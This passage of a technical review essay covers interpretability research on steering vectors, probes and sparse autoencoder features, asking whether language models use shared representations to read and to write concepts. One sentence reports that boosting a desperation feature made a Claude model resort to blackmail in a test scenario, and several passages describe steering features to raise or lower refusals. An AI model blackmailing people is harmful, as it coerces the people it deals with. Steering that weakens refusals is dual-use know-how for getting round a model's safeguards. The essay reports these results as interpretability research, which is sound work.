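In the middle layers, researchers have to estimate both directions from examples. The usual steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activity on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It ignores how much the activity varies within each group, which matters for detection. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups, the direction that best separates them relative to this variation is the discriminant

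$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, with $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$ and $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$. The concept raises both numbers by 1. For unrelated reasons, the first varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with one of 0.5. The discriminant is (0.25, 4), and its cosine with the mean difference is

$$\frac{0.25 + 4}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.25^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.75$$

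which corresponds to about 41 degrees. The best detector nearly ignores the first number because it is noisy, although the concept affects it just as much.

A standard measure of detection is the AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, the discriminant reaches 0.93 in this example and the mean difference 0.75. For steering, the order can reverse. Adding the mean difference moves the average state without the concept, (0, 0), to the average state with it, (1, 1). Adding the discriminant, scaled to the same length, moves it to about (0.09, 1.41). The discriminant then has 75% of the mean difference's effect if later layers use both numbers equally, but 41% more effect if they use only the second number. The best steering direction therefore depends on how later layers use the two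 numbers, which can't be determined from the covariance.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the mean difference the pattern and the discriminant the filter, terms that come from work on brain imaging. The pattern is the direction in which the concept changes the activity, and the filter is the direction from which one can best read the concept. In general they coincide only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. (Here the inverse covariance produces the detector, while in the theory of Park and colleagues it produces the steering vector. The two formulas use different covariances, one of activity and the other of word vectors.)

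A probe's direction also depends more on the sample than the mean difference does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each of its probes five times on overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar directions from a probe's five fits had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the mean difference, the median was 0.99 in both models.

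### Searching between the two directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between the two:

$$w_r \propto (\Sigma + rI)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The direction corrects strongly for the noise when $r$ is small and approaches the mean difference as $r$ grows. Here $r$ is in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension.

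Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they tested whether each direction separated true answers from false ones as the model read them, and whether adding the direction raised the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they tested detection on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and tested whether adding the direction made the model favour positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Adding a direction more strongly also changes unrelated predictions more, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

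Detection was best near $r = \tau$, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $r = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. In the exception, an early layer of Llama, the same direction was best for both.

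It is less certain whether the mean difference itself steers best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference in the main experiment. When detection and steering used the same texts, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the best directions for detection and steering stayed in the same order.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested a possible explanation for the split, that only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects the output. If so, a direction's steering effect, relative to that of $\Delta\mu$, should equal its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ times how much harder it can be pushed within the limit on side effects. At $r = \tau$, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in Qwen, the predicted relative effect was 0.33 and the measured effect was 0.25.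 Over the whole range of directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The detector thus seems to steer weakly because it contains little of the mean difference. The explanation is incomplete, since some intermediate directions for sentiment had larger effects than predicted (1.51 against 1.19 at $100\tau$ in Qwen).

These results favour a shared representation more than the title's question suggests. Sadeghi and Becker computed $\Delta\mu$ from states recorded while the model read other people's answers and reviews, and adding it changed which answers and words the model preferred. A state recorded during recognition can therefore influence generation, though this doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses it that way.

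They also transferred directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. This was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 pairs, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, which may account for some of the loss in steering. Probes may also transfer more easily because many directions can detect a concept well enough, so a small error in the map does less harm.

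### A vector that does both, and a detector that does not steer

Galeone and colleagues found that one vector in Gemma 2-2B-it both detected and controlled the output format. When asked for JSON, a data format that starts with a brace, the model always wrapped its answer in code fences, which are lines of three backticks. The researchers subtracted the fence's unembedding vector from the opening brace's. Activity along the resulting direction separated fenced from clean answers, and adding the direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions did so.

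Detection and control match in large part because of how Galeone and colleagues built the vector. Apart from the final rescaling, activity along this direction is the difference between the two tokens' scores, so near the output it almost has to predict which one the model will write, and adding the vector has to favour the brace. The vector detects what the model is about to write rather than a format in text it reads. When Galeone and colleagues instead built a detector from the average activity on fenced and clean answers, it was nearly perpendicular to this vector.

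A probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented names from 50 about real ones from layer 5 onwards (AUC 1.000), but it gave little control over the model. Surface differences between the names may have helped the probe, since the length of the name's input vector alone gave 83% accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones with an AUC of 0.993, which suggests that the model represents how familiar a name is.

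Galeone and colleagues built one detection direction from the mean difference and another from unembedding vectors. For the second, they averaged the vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted those of confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They also used this second method to build the refusal direction, from words such as "No" and "cannot".

| Directions compared | Cosine |
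|---|---|
| Detection from chosen words, and refusal | 0.12 |
| Detection from the mean difference, and refusal | −0.06 |
| The two detection directions | 0.11 |

Both detection directions separated invented from real names almost perfectly, although they are about 83 degrees apart. Even perpendicular directions can detect the same concept. For example, if a concept raises two numbers that both have little noise, the direction (1, 0) detects it from the first number alone, and (0, 1) detects it from the second.

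The cosine of 0.12 is above the chance level of about 0.02, and the same construction gave between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this consistency as a finding about how models separate detection from control. However, the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all token vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another, these overlaps alone would give

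$$\frac{1/20}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

The value may therefore be similar in every model because of the choice of words. Instruction tuning also barely changed the cosine (0.1197 before and 0.1200 after), as we would expect if the training left the unembedding matrix almost unchanged.

The steering results don't depend on this calculation. Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often, when the aim was to make it refuse more. Adding the detection direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues then rotated that direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They didn't test the unrotated direction on this set, so the increase may not be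 due to the rotation. In a preliminary test with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotated one raised them to 90%.

Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they built the detector from activity, the cosine was near chance for both the format and invented entities, although only the format was easy to steer. The two cases differed in how well the steering direction worked as a detector, with an AUC of about 1 for the format and about 0.7 for invented entities. Llama 3.2 1B gives another reason for caution, because it refused every invented entity despite a cosine of only 0.20. They contrast Llama with Gemma and call the pair a double dissociation between detecting and acting. But they acknowledge that some information about familiarity must have reached Llama's output, because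 it still answered questions about real entities.

Other measurements do predict how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a model's own unembedding can read each concept from a middle layer, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering across concepts in five models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of how well two groups of activations separate also predict steering. Both papers compared concepts or datasets. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) looked at individual cases within a single medical task and found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (−0.002).

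### Two representations, or one seen through noise?

A large angle can arise from a single representation. Suppose $c$ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated variation that affects two numbers in the network's activity:

$$h = (c + kn,\; n)$$

The mean difference is $(1, 0)$, because the concept changes only the first number. The best detector is $(1, -k)$, which subtracts the noise and recovers $c$ exactly. The cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so with $k = 8.2$ it is 0.12, the value that Galeone and colleagues measured. This network stores the concept only once, even though its best detector is almost perpendicular to the change the concept causes.

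Something similar happens in a real model. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asked for JSON and a user who asked for plain text. They predicted from the model's activity which instruction it would follow. The cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant averaged only 0.022 in magnitude, although both came from the same two groups of examples. Such a small cosine can't be evidence of two representations, because the covariance alone turns one direction into the other.

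That relation can't be evidence of a single representation either, because it follows from the definitions and holds for any two groups of activity, whatever the network does with them. Matching directions wouldn't prove there is a single representation, since two components could compute a concept separately and write their results along the same direction.

Steering results from the same study again showed that a direction that detects well may not steer well. The discriminant separated the outcomes best, but adding it raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. At a lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while the individual probes reached only 0.11 to 0.26. Averaging probably helps because it keeps what the conflicts have in common and cancels some of what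 is peculiar to each. The comparison did not include the mean difference.

But correlated noise can't fully explain the result on invented entities. Noise alone should have left the mean difference steering the model towards refusal, and it did the reverse. The choice of examples offers a better explanation. Galeone and colleagues compared invented with real names, regardless of how the model responded. In a related experiment, Sadeghi and Becker compared factual questions that the model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions that it did. The model's main response was "I don't know" for 68% to 92% of the questions in the first group. Adding the mean difference between the two groups raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, and by 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

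The first mean difference mainly contains the effect of reading an unfamiliar name, while the second contains the state that precedes abstaining. Unfamiliarity and abstention may therefore have different directions even if one leads to the other, as $u$ and $d$ do in the toy network. Galeone and colleagues also added their directions only in the last six layers, which may be too late for the model to turn unfamiliarity into a refusal.

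For some concepts, the direction that detects the concept also controls the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction along which activity differs between languages reliably changed the language several models wrote in. Removing that direction didn't completely erase the language, so the direction is only part of what represents it.

A fairer test would compare two mean differences instead of a detector and a steering vector. One would be measured while the model reads examples of a concept and the other just before it produces them, with the likely next words matched so that the reading difference doesn't just reflect what the model is about to output. Researchers could then remove the reading difference and see whether generation suffers. The result would depend on which direction they remove. Galeone and colleagues removed a detection direction and found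 that the model's predictions hardly changed, but other detection directions remained. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, removing a filter disables only one detector, while removing the pattern removes the information that any linear detector could use.

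## Do the same features fire when a model reads a concept and when it writes it?

Researchers can check whether the sparse autoencoder features that respond to a concept in the input also help the model write it, instead of computing one detection direction and one steering direction for the concept.

Many features would fire during both reading and writing even in a model with separate pathways for the two, because a language model predicts the next token at every position, including in text that somebody else wrote. After "She gave him a broad", it predicts "smile" no matter who wrote those words. Once it has written "smile", it processes the word as it would process a user's. The model's activity is the same whenever the text so far is the same. Testing whether a feature that registers a concept already in the text can also make the model write it is therefore more informative than checking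 whether the feature fires in both cases.

### Eyes, smiles and cats

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, includes a study of how Claude models process pictures made of text. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, while SVG is code that describes shapes. In dictionaries trained on a middle layer, the researchers found a feature that was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that drew eyes in SVG code with all comments and labels removed, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

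The feature's activity depended on context. An @ activated it only after lines that could be the top of a head, and an SVG circle only after the outline of a face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the activity disappeared. In a human-drawn dog, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. These features seem to track what a shape depicts, as far as that can be inferred from the preceding text.

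To test generation, the researchers gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar picture. Steering against a "say smile" feature turned the smile into a frown. At intermediate strength, the mouth was straight. Steering against the same feature produced a frown in ASCII too. Steering towards "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and steering towards "say wrinkles" added wrinkles. The researchers had found these features by their activity on ordinary sentences about each concept, so features identified in prose could control drawings in code.

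However, all three are what Anthropic calls motor features, which promote particular words. Perceptual features, which respond to a concept in the input, steered less well. The researchers gave no success rates, and none of the successes they named used the eye feature. These steering results are good evidence that a feature can serve several formats, but weaker evidence that it can serve both reading and writing. The "say smile" feature was also active on the ASCII face just before the smile, but the model was probably predicting a smile rather than recognizing one.

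A driving model provides similar evidence outside language. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. The features that responded to an edit also tended to increase braking when the researchers boosted them directly. But a driving model needs to detect a red light mainly to act on it, whereas a language model reads about many things that it shouldn't mention in its answer.

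### Grammar across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues tested more directly whether features involved in detection can also steer the model's output. They studied concepts such as plural number and past tense in 23 languages, using Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer and picked the 32 features from that layer that most influenced the probe. For a given concept, these sets overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it.

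They then removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, and the probes' accuracy in Llama fell to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Because the probes and the features came from the same layer, this result shows what the probes use but not what the model uses to judge grammar.

The second experiment does involve the model's own output. For each concept, Brinkmann and colleagues set one of the shared features to a multiple of its usual maximum while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected the other concepts. So a feature chosen for its role in detecting a concept could also make the model write that concept.

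The method needed a different strength for each concept and language, and it sometimes failed or produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also observed informally that some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on generation. They suspect that understanding a concept is intrinsically different from generating it. A simpler explanation is that a probe can use features that the later layers do not use.

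### A word that the model plans to write

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clearer case of one feature with both roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers rather than reconstructing the activity at one layer. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

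A feature for "green" played the same role in another poem. It is also active on the word "green", including misspellings, in many kinds of text. When the researchers injected this feature or the one for "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, a line about bookshelves became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The same feature can thus represent a word the model is reading or one it plans to write.

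In the experiment that varied its position, the injection worked only at the line break, so the effect depends on the rest of the computation as well as on the feature. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, there may have been no planning, or the dictionary may lack features for it.

The same model also has separate features for reading and writing a concept. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the researchers identified a group of "capital" features that activates a "say a capital" group, which activates "say Austin". When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. This fits the read-out hypothesis, which predicts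 that the features for reading a concept activate separate features for writing it.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this division of labour across all the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 100 random features per layer. They multiplied each feature's vector by the unembedding matrix, after rescaling, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Call this list $\ell$, and let $T$ be the set of tokens on which the feature is most active in a large collection of text. The input score is the share of $T$ that is also on the list:

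$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they boosted the feature while the model continued the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In each run $M$, they took the highest-ranked token from $\ell$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and computed

$$P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P(M_{\text{boosted}}) - P(M_{\text{normal}})$$

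where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the output score is roughly the probability that the boost adds.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Boosting it moderately had no clear effect, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it by a suitable amount led the model to continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

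In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted not the word they represented but a word that usually appears with it. For example, boosting a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

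Arad and colleagues also found that selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse features had done badly. Another language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it fitted the instruction. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result in Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

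These are gains of 1.9 and 1.2 times. The researchers report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their results with lower figures published by the AxBench team. Each concept was also paired with a particular feature, so dropping a feature removed its concept from the average, and the remaining concepts may have been easier. Requesting the concept in the prompt still scored about 1.07. The output score may not be the best criterion for selecting features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that a criterion based on changes in the model's confidence about its next token selected better features in all three models it tested.

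### Two features for green

Even features that respond to the same word and promote the same tokens can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two middle-layer features that both fired on the question "What is the color of grass?" and both promoted words for green. Inhibiting one of them changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

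The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So both features contributed to writing green, but in different ways, and which one mattered depended on the question.

The researchers then tested whether a feature's connections can predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.446 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes. When it saw the texts and the later features that each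 feature connects to, it scored 0.381, and with all three kinds of information it scored 0.355. Connections helped more than token lists, but the predictions were still poor.

Features related to desperation showed a similar contrast. One connected to later features for describing a willingness to act, and another to features for acting on it. Boosting the second made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refuses to take part in, while boosting the first did not.

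### A shared middle with specialized ends

The evidence for shared features and the evidence for separate input and output features come largely from different layers. The features for eyes and for grammar came from dictionaries of middle layers. The features that Arad and colleagues could clearly classify as input or output features came from the first half and the last third of the network. Both results would make sense if early features detect words and shapes, middle features represent concepts, and late features turn those concepts into particular words. Reading and writing would then use many of the same middle features, even though early and late features differ.

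Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with others that varied with the language. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language each time. In a wider set of translated paragraphs, versions in different languages shared more features in the model's middle layers than near the input or output.

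In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined features through their weights instead of their activity. For each feature, they compared the vector that determines when it fires with the embedding matrix, and the vector it contributes with the unembedding matrix. They then counted how many features matched a coherent group of tokens in each comparison.

| Study | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
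|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma 2 | High input scores | Low scores on both | High output scores |
| Liu and Deng, Llama 3.1 8B | Many features match input tokens | Under 1% match on either side at layer 11 | Over half match output tokens at the last layer |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features differ by language | More features shared across languages | Features differ by language |

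The middle features can strongly affect the output even though they match few tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied features after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

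Hoang and colleagues also asked whether a feature affects the output in the same way each time. They removed the feature in $n$ different contexts and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. With $v_i$ as the direction of the change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if removal always changes the scores in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated.

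Few features had consistent effects. Among features tied to facts about which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects that followed a single direction. Among features tied to operations such as copying or applying a rule from the prompt, only 3 of 239 did. A feature that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can't have a fixed effect on the vocabulary. A middle feature can therefore matter for generation and still be a poor choice for steering.

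A model with two separate pathways would also have input features at one end and output features at the other, so these results don't establish a shared middle. The best evidence against complete separation comes from the features for "green" and for grammar, which respond to a concept in the input and can also make the model write it. None of these studies removed a single middle feature and then compared the model's ability to judge a concept with its ability to produce it.

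### How much of the split comes from the measurements?

Arad and colleagues' scores can exaggerate the split because they treat a concept as a list of single tokens. After reading "primary", a model is likely to write "school" and unlikely to write "primary" again, so the feature that registers "primary" gets a low output score even if it works correctly. "The last word was 'primary'" and "the next word is 'primary'" are also different pieces of information, so it is no surprise that they have different features.

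The best layers for steering may be different for a broader behaviour such as refusal. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly they had to boost features related to refusal before Gemma 2 9B refused at least ten percentage points more often. In layer 20, about halfway through the model, 73 of 75 features reached this threshold. In layer 36, only 54 of 100 did. Pushing the late features strongly in the opposite direction reduced refusals, so they did have an effect, but they needed a larger boost than the experiment allowed. Token lists would be a poor guide to a behaviour like refusal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives directions for concepts described by whole phrases, which might allow a fairer version of the two scores.

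The input score also depends on weight tying. It uses the unembedding matrix even for early features, which works in Gemma 2 because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, Liu and Deng found almost no early features that matched coherent tokens through the unembedding, though many did through the embedding. The input score would probably miss most of these features. But the division appeared in Llama too, so it doesn't depend on tying.

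Dictionary training is a more serious source of error. Because an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the activity, some of its features may represent information that later layers never use. A larger dictionary may also replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls feature splitting. The two green features could be fragments of one representation that the dictionary divided. Lindsey and colleagues warn that distinct features can contribute to the same mechanism, so counting shared features may underestimate how much reading and writing share.

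How well a feature steers also depends on the rest of the dictionary. Khan and colleagues found that features with many similar neighbours tended to need a smaller boost, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. Their explanation is that adding one feature's vector also moves activity along its neighbours' vectors, which may promote the same behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, and that picking those with the highest activation statistics was not the best strategy.

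Different kinds of dictionary also give different results for the same layer. Hoang and colleagues found that 14% of country features in one kind of dictionary had effects with a simple structure, usually one with several directions, compared with 30% in another kind and 36% in a third. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with frozen, randomly initialized parts performed about as well as fully trained ones at probing and causal editing. A neat division among features is therefore weak evidence of a division in the model unless other methods find it too.

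Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, provide evidence that relies much less on token lists or dictionaries. They built steering vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning cats or answering with many emoji, mostly from averages and differences of ordinary activity. The vectors worked better when that activity was recorded before the behaviour than after it. Those taken from the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average across three models. Those taken from the end of a finished answer to such a prompt succeeded 24.8% of the time, and averaging over the answer text alone gave 19.8%.

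Part of this difference may arise because a model at the end of an answer is preparing to stop. But vectors from finished answers sometimes worked, and their useful part pointed partly in the same direction as the activity recorded before the behaviour. We would expect this if a model reading an answer full of emoji is also predicting the next emoji.

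## Where between input and output is a recognized concept lost?

Some of the activity that registers a concept can also make a model express it, so a model that recognizes a concept but doesn't express it needs an explanation. In the toy network with $u$ and $d$, three faults could each make the network name a capital for Norlandia. The first layer may never set $u$, so the information is missing. The layer that reads $u$ may come before the layer that sets it, so the information arrives too late. Or the weight $g$ between them may be 0, so there is no connection. The network fails to recognize the name only in the first case; in the other two, it has a representation but doesn't use it.

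### A sum that arrives too late

Arithmetic provides the clearest case, and here recognition is weaker than generation. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. All four could work out 5 + 8, but they usually accepted a solution to a word problem that gave the sum as 16 and repeated 16 as the final answer.

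Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, and ended with "The above reasoning is", which the model had to continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Faulty solutions had a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer, or in both. A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version, so a model that rejected everything would score zero.

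| Model | Completes the sum | Detects an error in the sum only | Detects the same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 100% | 90% | 41% |

To find the circuit that detects errors, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection between two components contributes to the verdict. Patching each connection from a faulty solution into the correct one would take a separate run every time, so they used a faster approximation:

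$$\text{effect} \approx \left|\left(z_{\text{faulty}} - z_{\text{correct}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $z$ is the activity that passes along the connection, and $P$ is the difference between the scores of "invalid" and "valid". The derivative measures how sensitive that difference is to $z$, and one backward pass computes it for all connections. The researchers added connections in order of their estimated effect until the circuit alone reproduced between 99% and 101% of the model's preference. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They repeated the search for eight differently worded templates. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, and these 53 alone almost reproduced the preference.

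Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Many involved what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the answer. If the solution gives the sum as 16 and the answer as 13, such a head links the two 1s strongly but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, all the digits match, as they do in a correct solution. The head therefore responds to whether the two numbers agree, not to whether either is right.

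The researchers tested this by patching. While a model read a solution with 16 in both places, they replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5 1.5B) with those from a solution where only the sum was wrong. All four models then detected the error much more often. But the researchers also multiplied the patched patterns by more than three, so although the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, it doesn't show how strongly they do so in an ordinary run.

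The models compute the correct sum in higher layers than the consistency heads. A second circuit search, for completing "5 + 8 =", found connections mostly in the higher layers, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B a probe could read the correct sum only from those layers. A head in layer 12 can read what the first 11 layers wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 20 wrote, even at those positions. A result from a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model outputs it as a token. The consistency heads therefore finish their comparison before the correct sum is available.

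Bertolazzi and colleagues then took the activity of layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum in Qwen2.5 1.5B and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on the doubly wrong solutions from about 12% to about 93%. It probably worked because it gave the consistency heads a mismatch to detect. At the "1" of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so its late activity should favour "3", and the intervention adds that activity at the written "6". Similar interventions helped the Qwen math model and Phi-3 considerably, but Llama gained much less.

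Bad timing explains much of this failure, but a missing connection between the computed sum and the written number also contributes. Probes could read the sum moderately well from the middle layers of both Phi-3 and the Qwen math model. Phi-3 detected the double error most often, as the timing account predicts, but the Qwen math model detected it least often. The highest layers run after the sum is ready and could in principle compare it with the written number, but in these models they mostly don't.

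The models appear to form one representation of the correct sum, not two, and they use it when completing the sum. When judging a solution, they rely on a simpler substitute, whether two written numbers match. The repair shows that the checking circuit can use activity from the model's own prediction once that activity reaches it, as the read-out hypothesis predicts. However, these are small models and easy sums, and larger models may check arithmetic differently.

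### From the text to the verdict

In the arithmetic study, the researchers could trace the missing information to particular layers. Waldis and colleagues asked more broadly whether errors of judgement arise while a model reads a text or while it produces the verdict. Their five tasks covered grammar, stereotypes, coherent reasoning, everyday knowledge and other people's beliefs. In one item, Ali is 35 years older than Wei, and the task is to decide whether it makes sense that Ali is Wei's child.

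Separate probes for the text and the answer were trained at each layer to predict the correct verdict. Across models, tasks and prompts, the accuracy of the text probes had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the accuracy of the models' answers, compared with 0.62 for the answer probes.

These two numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the negative correlation combines different tasks, some of which are easy to probe but hard to answer. Across items within a task, the text probes correlated positively with the models' answers (0.15 to 0.37), though less strongly than the answer probes did (0.22 to 0.70). The answer probes also have an advantage that has little to do with judgement, because the activity at the token "yes" encodes the word itself, and a probe can partly work out the model's answer from that. The layer-by-layer results support this suspicion, since the answer probes agreed most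 with the models' answers in the early layers, where activity still largely reflects the token's identity.

The causal test doesn't depend on probes. Waldis and colleagues placed the instruction before the text and prevented later tokens from attending to it. Blocking it only for the text's tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while blocking it for the answer too lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give 50%, so most of the larger loss probably came from the models lacking information about what kind of answer to give. The text probes lost only 0.8 points in both cases.

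The small effect of the first block is the more informative result, because it shows that a model can encode most of what the answer requires without access to the question while it processes the text. Simply changing the order of the prompt supports the same conclusion. Average accuracy was about 66% with the instruction first and 63% with the text first, even though attention can't carry the instruction back to text that precedes it.

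When a text probe succeeds on an item that the model gets wrong, the error probably doesn't come from missing information, unless the probe has learned the task by itself, which the researchers checked for with control tasks. More plausibly, the model fails to connect the text to its answer. But the study can't show whether the text and the answer share a representation, because the researchers trained separate probes for the two and didn't test whether a probe from one position works at the other.

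### Facts that a model can check but not recall

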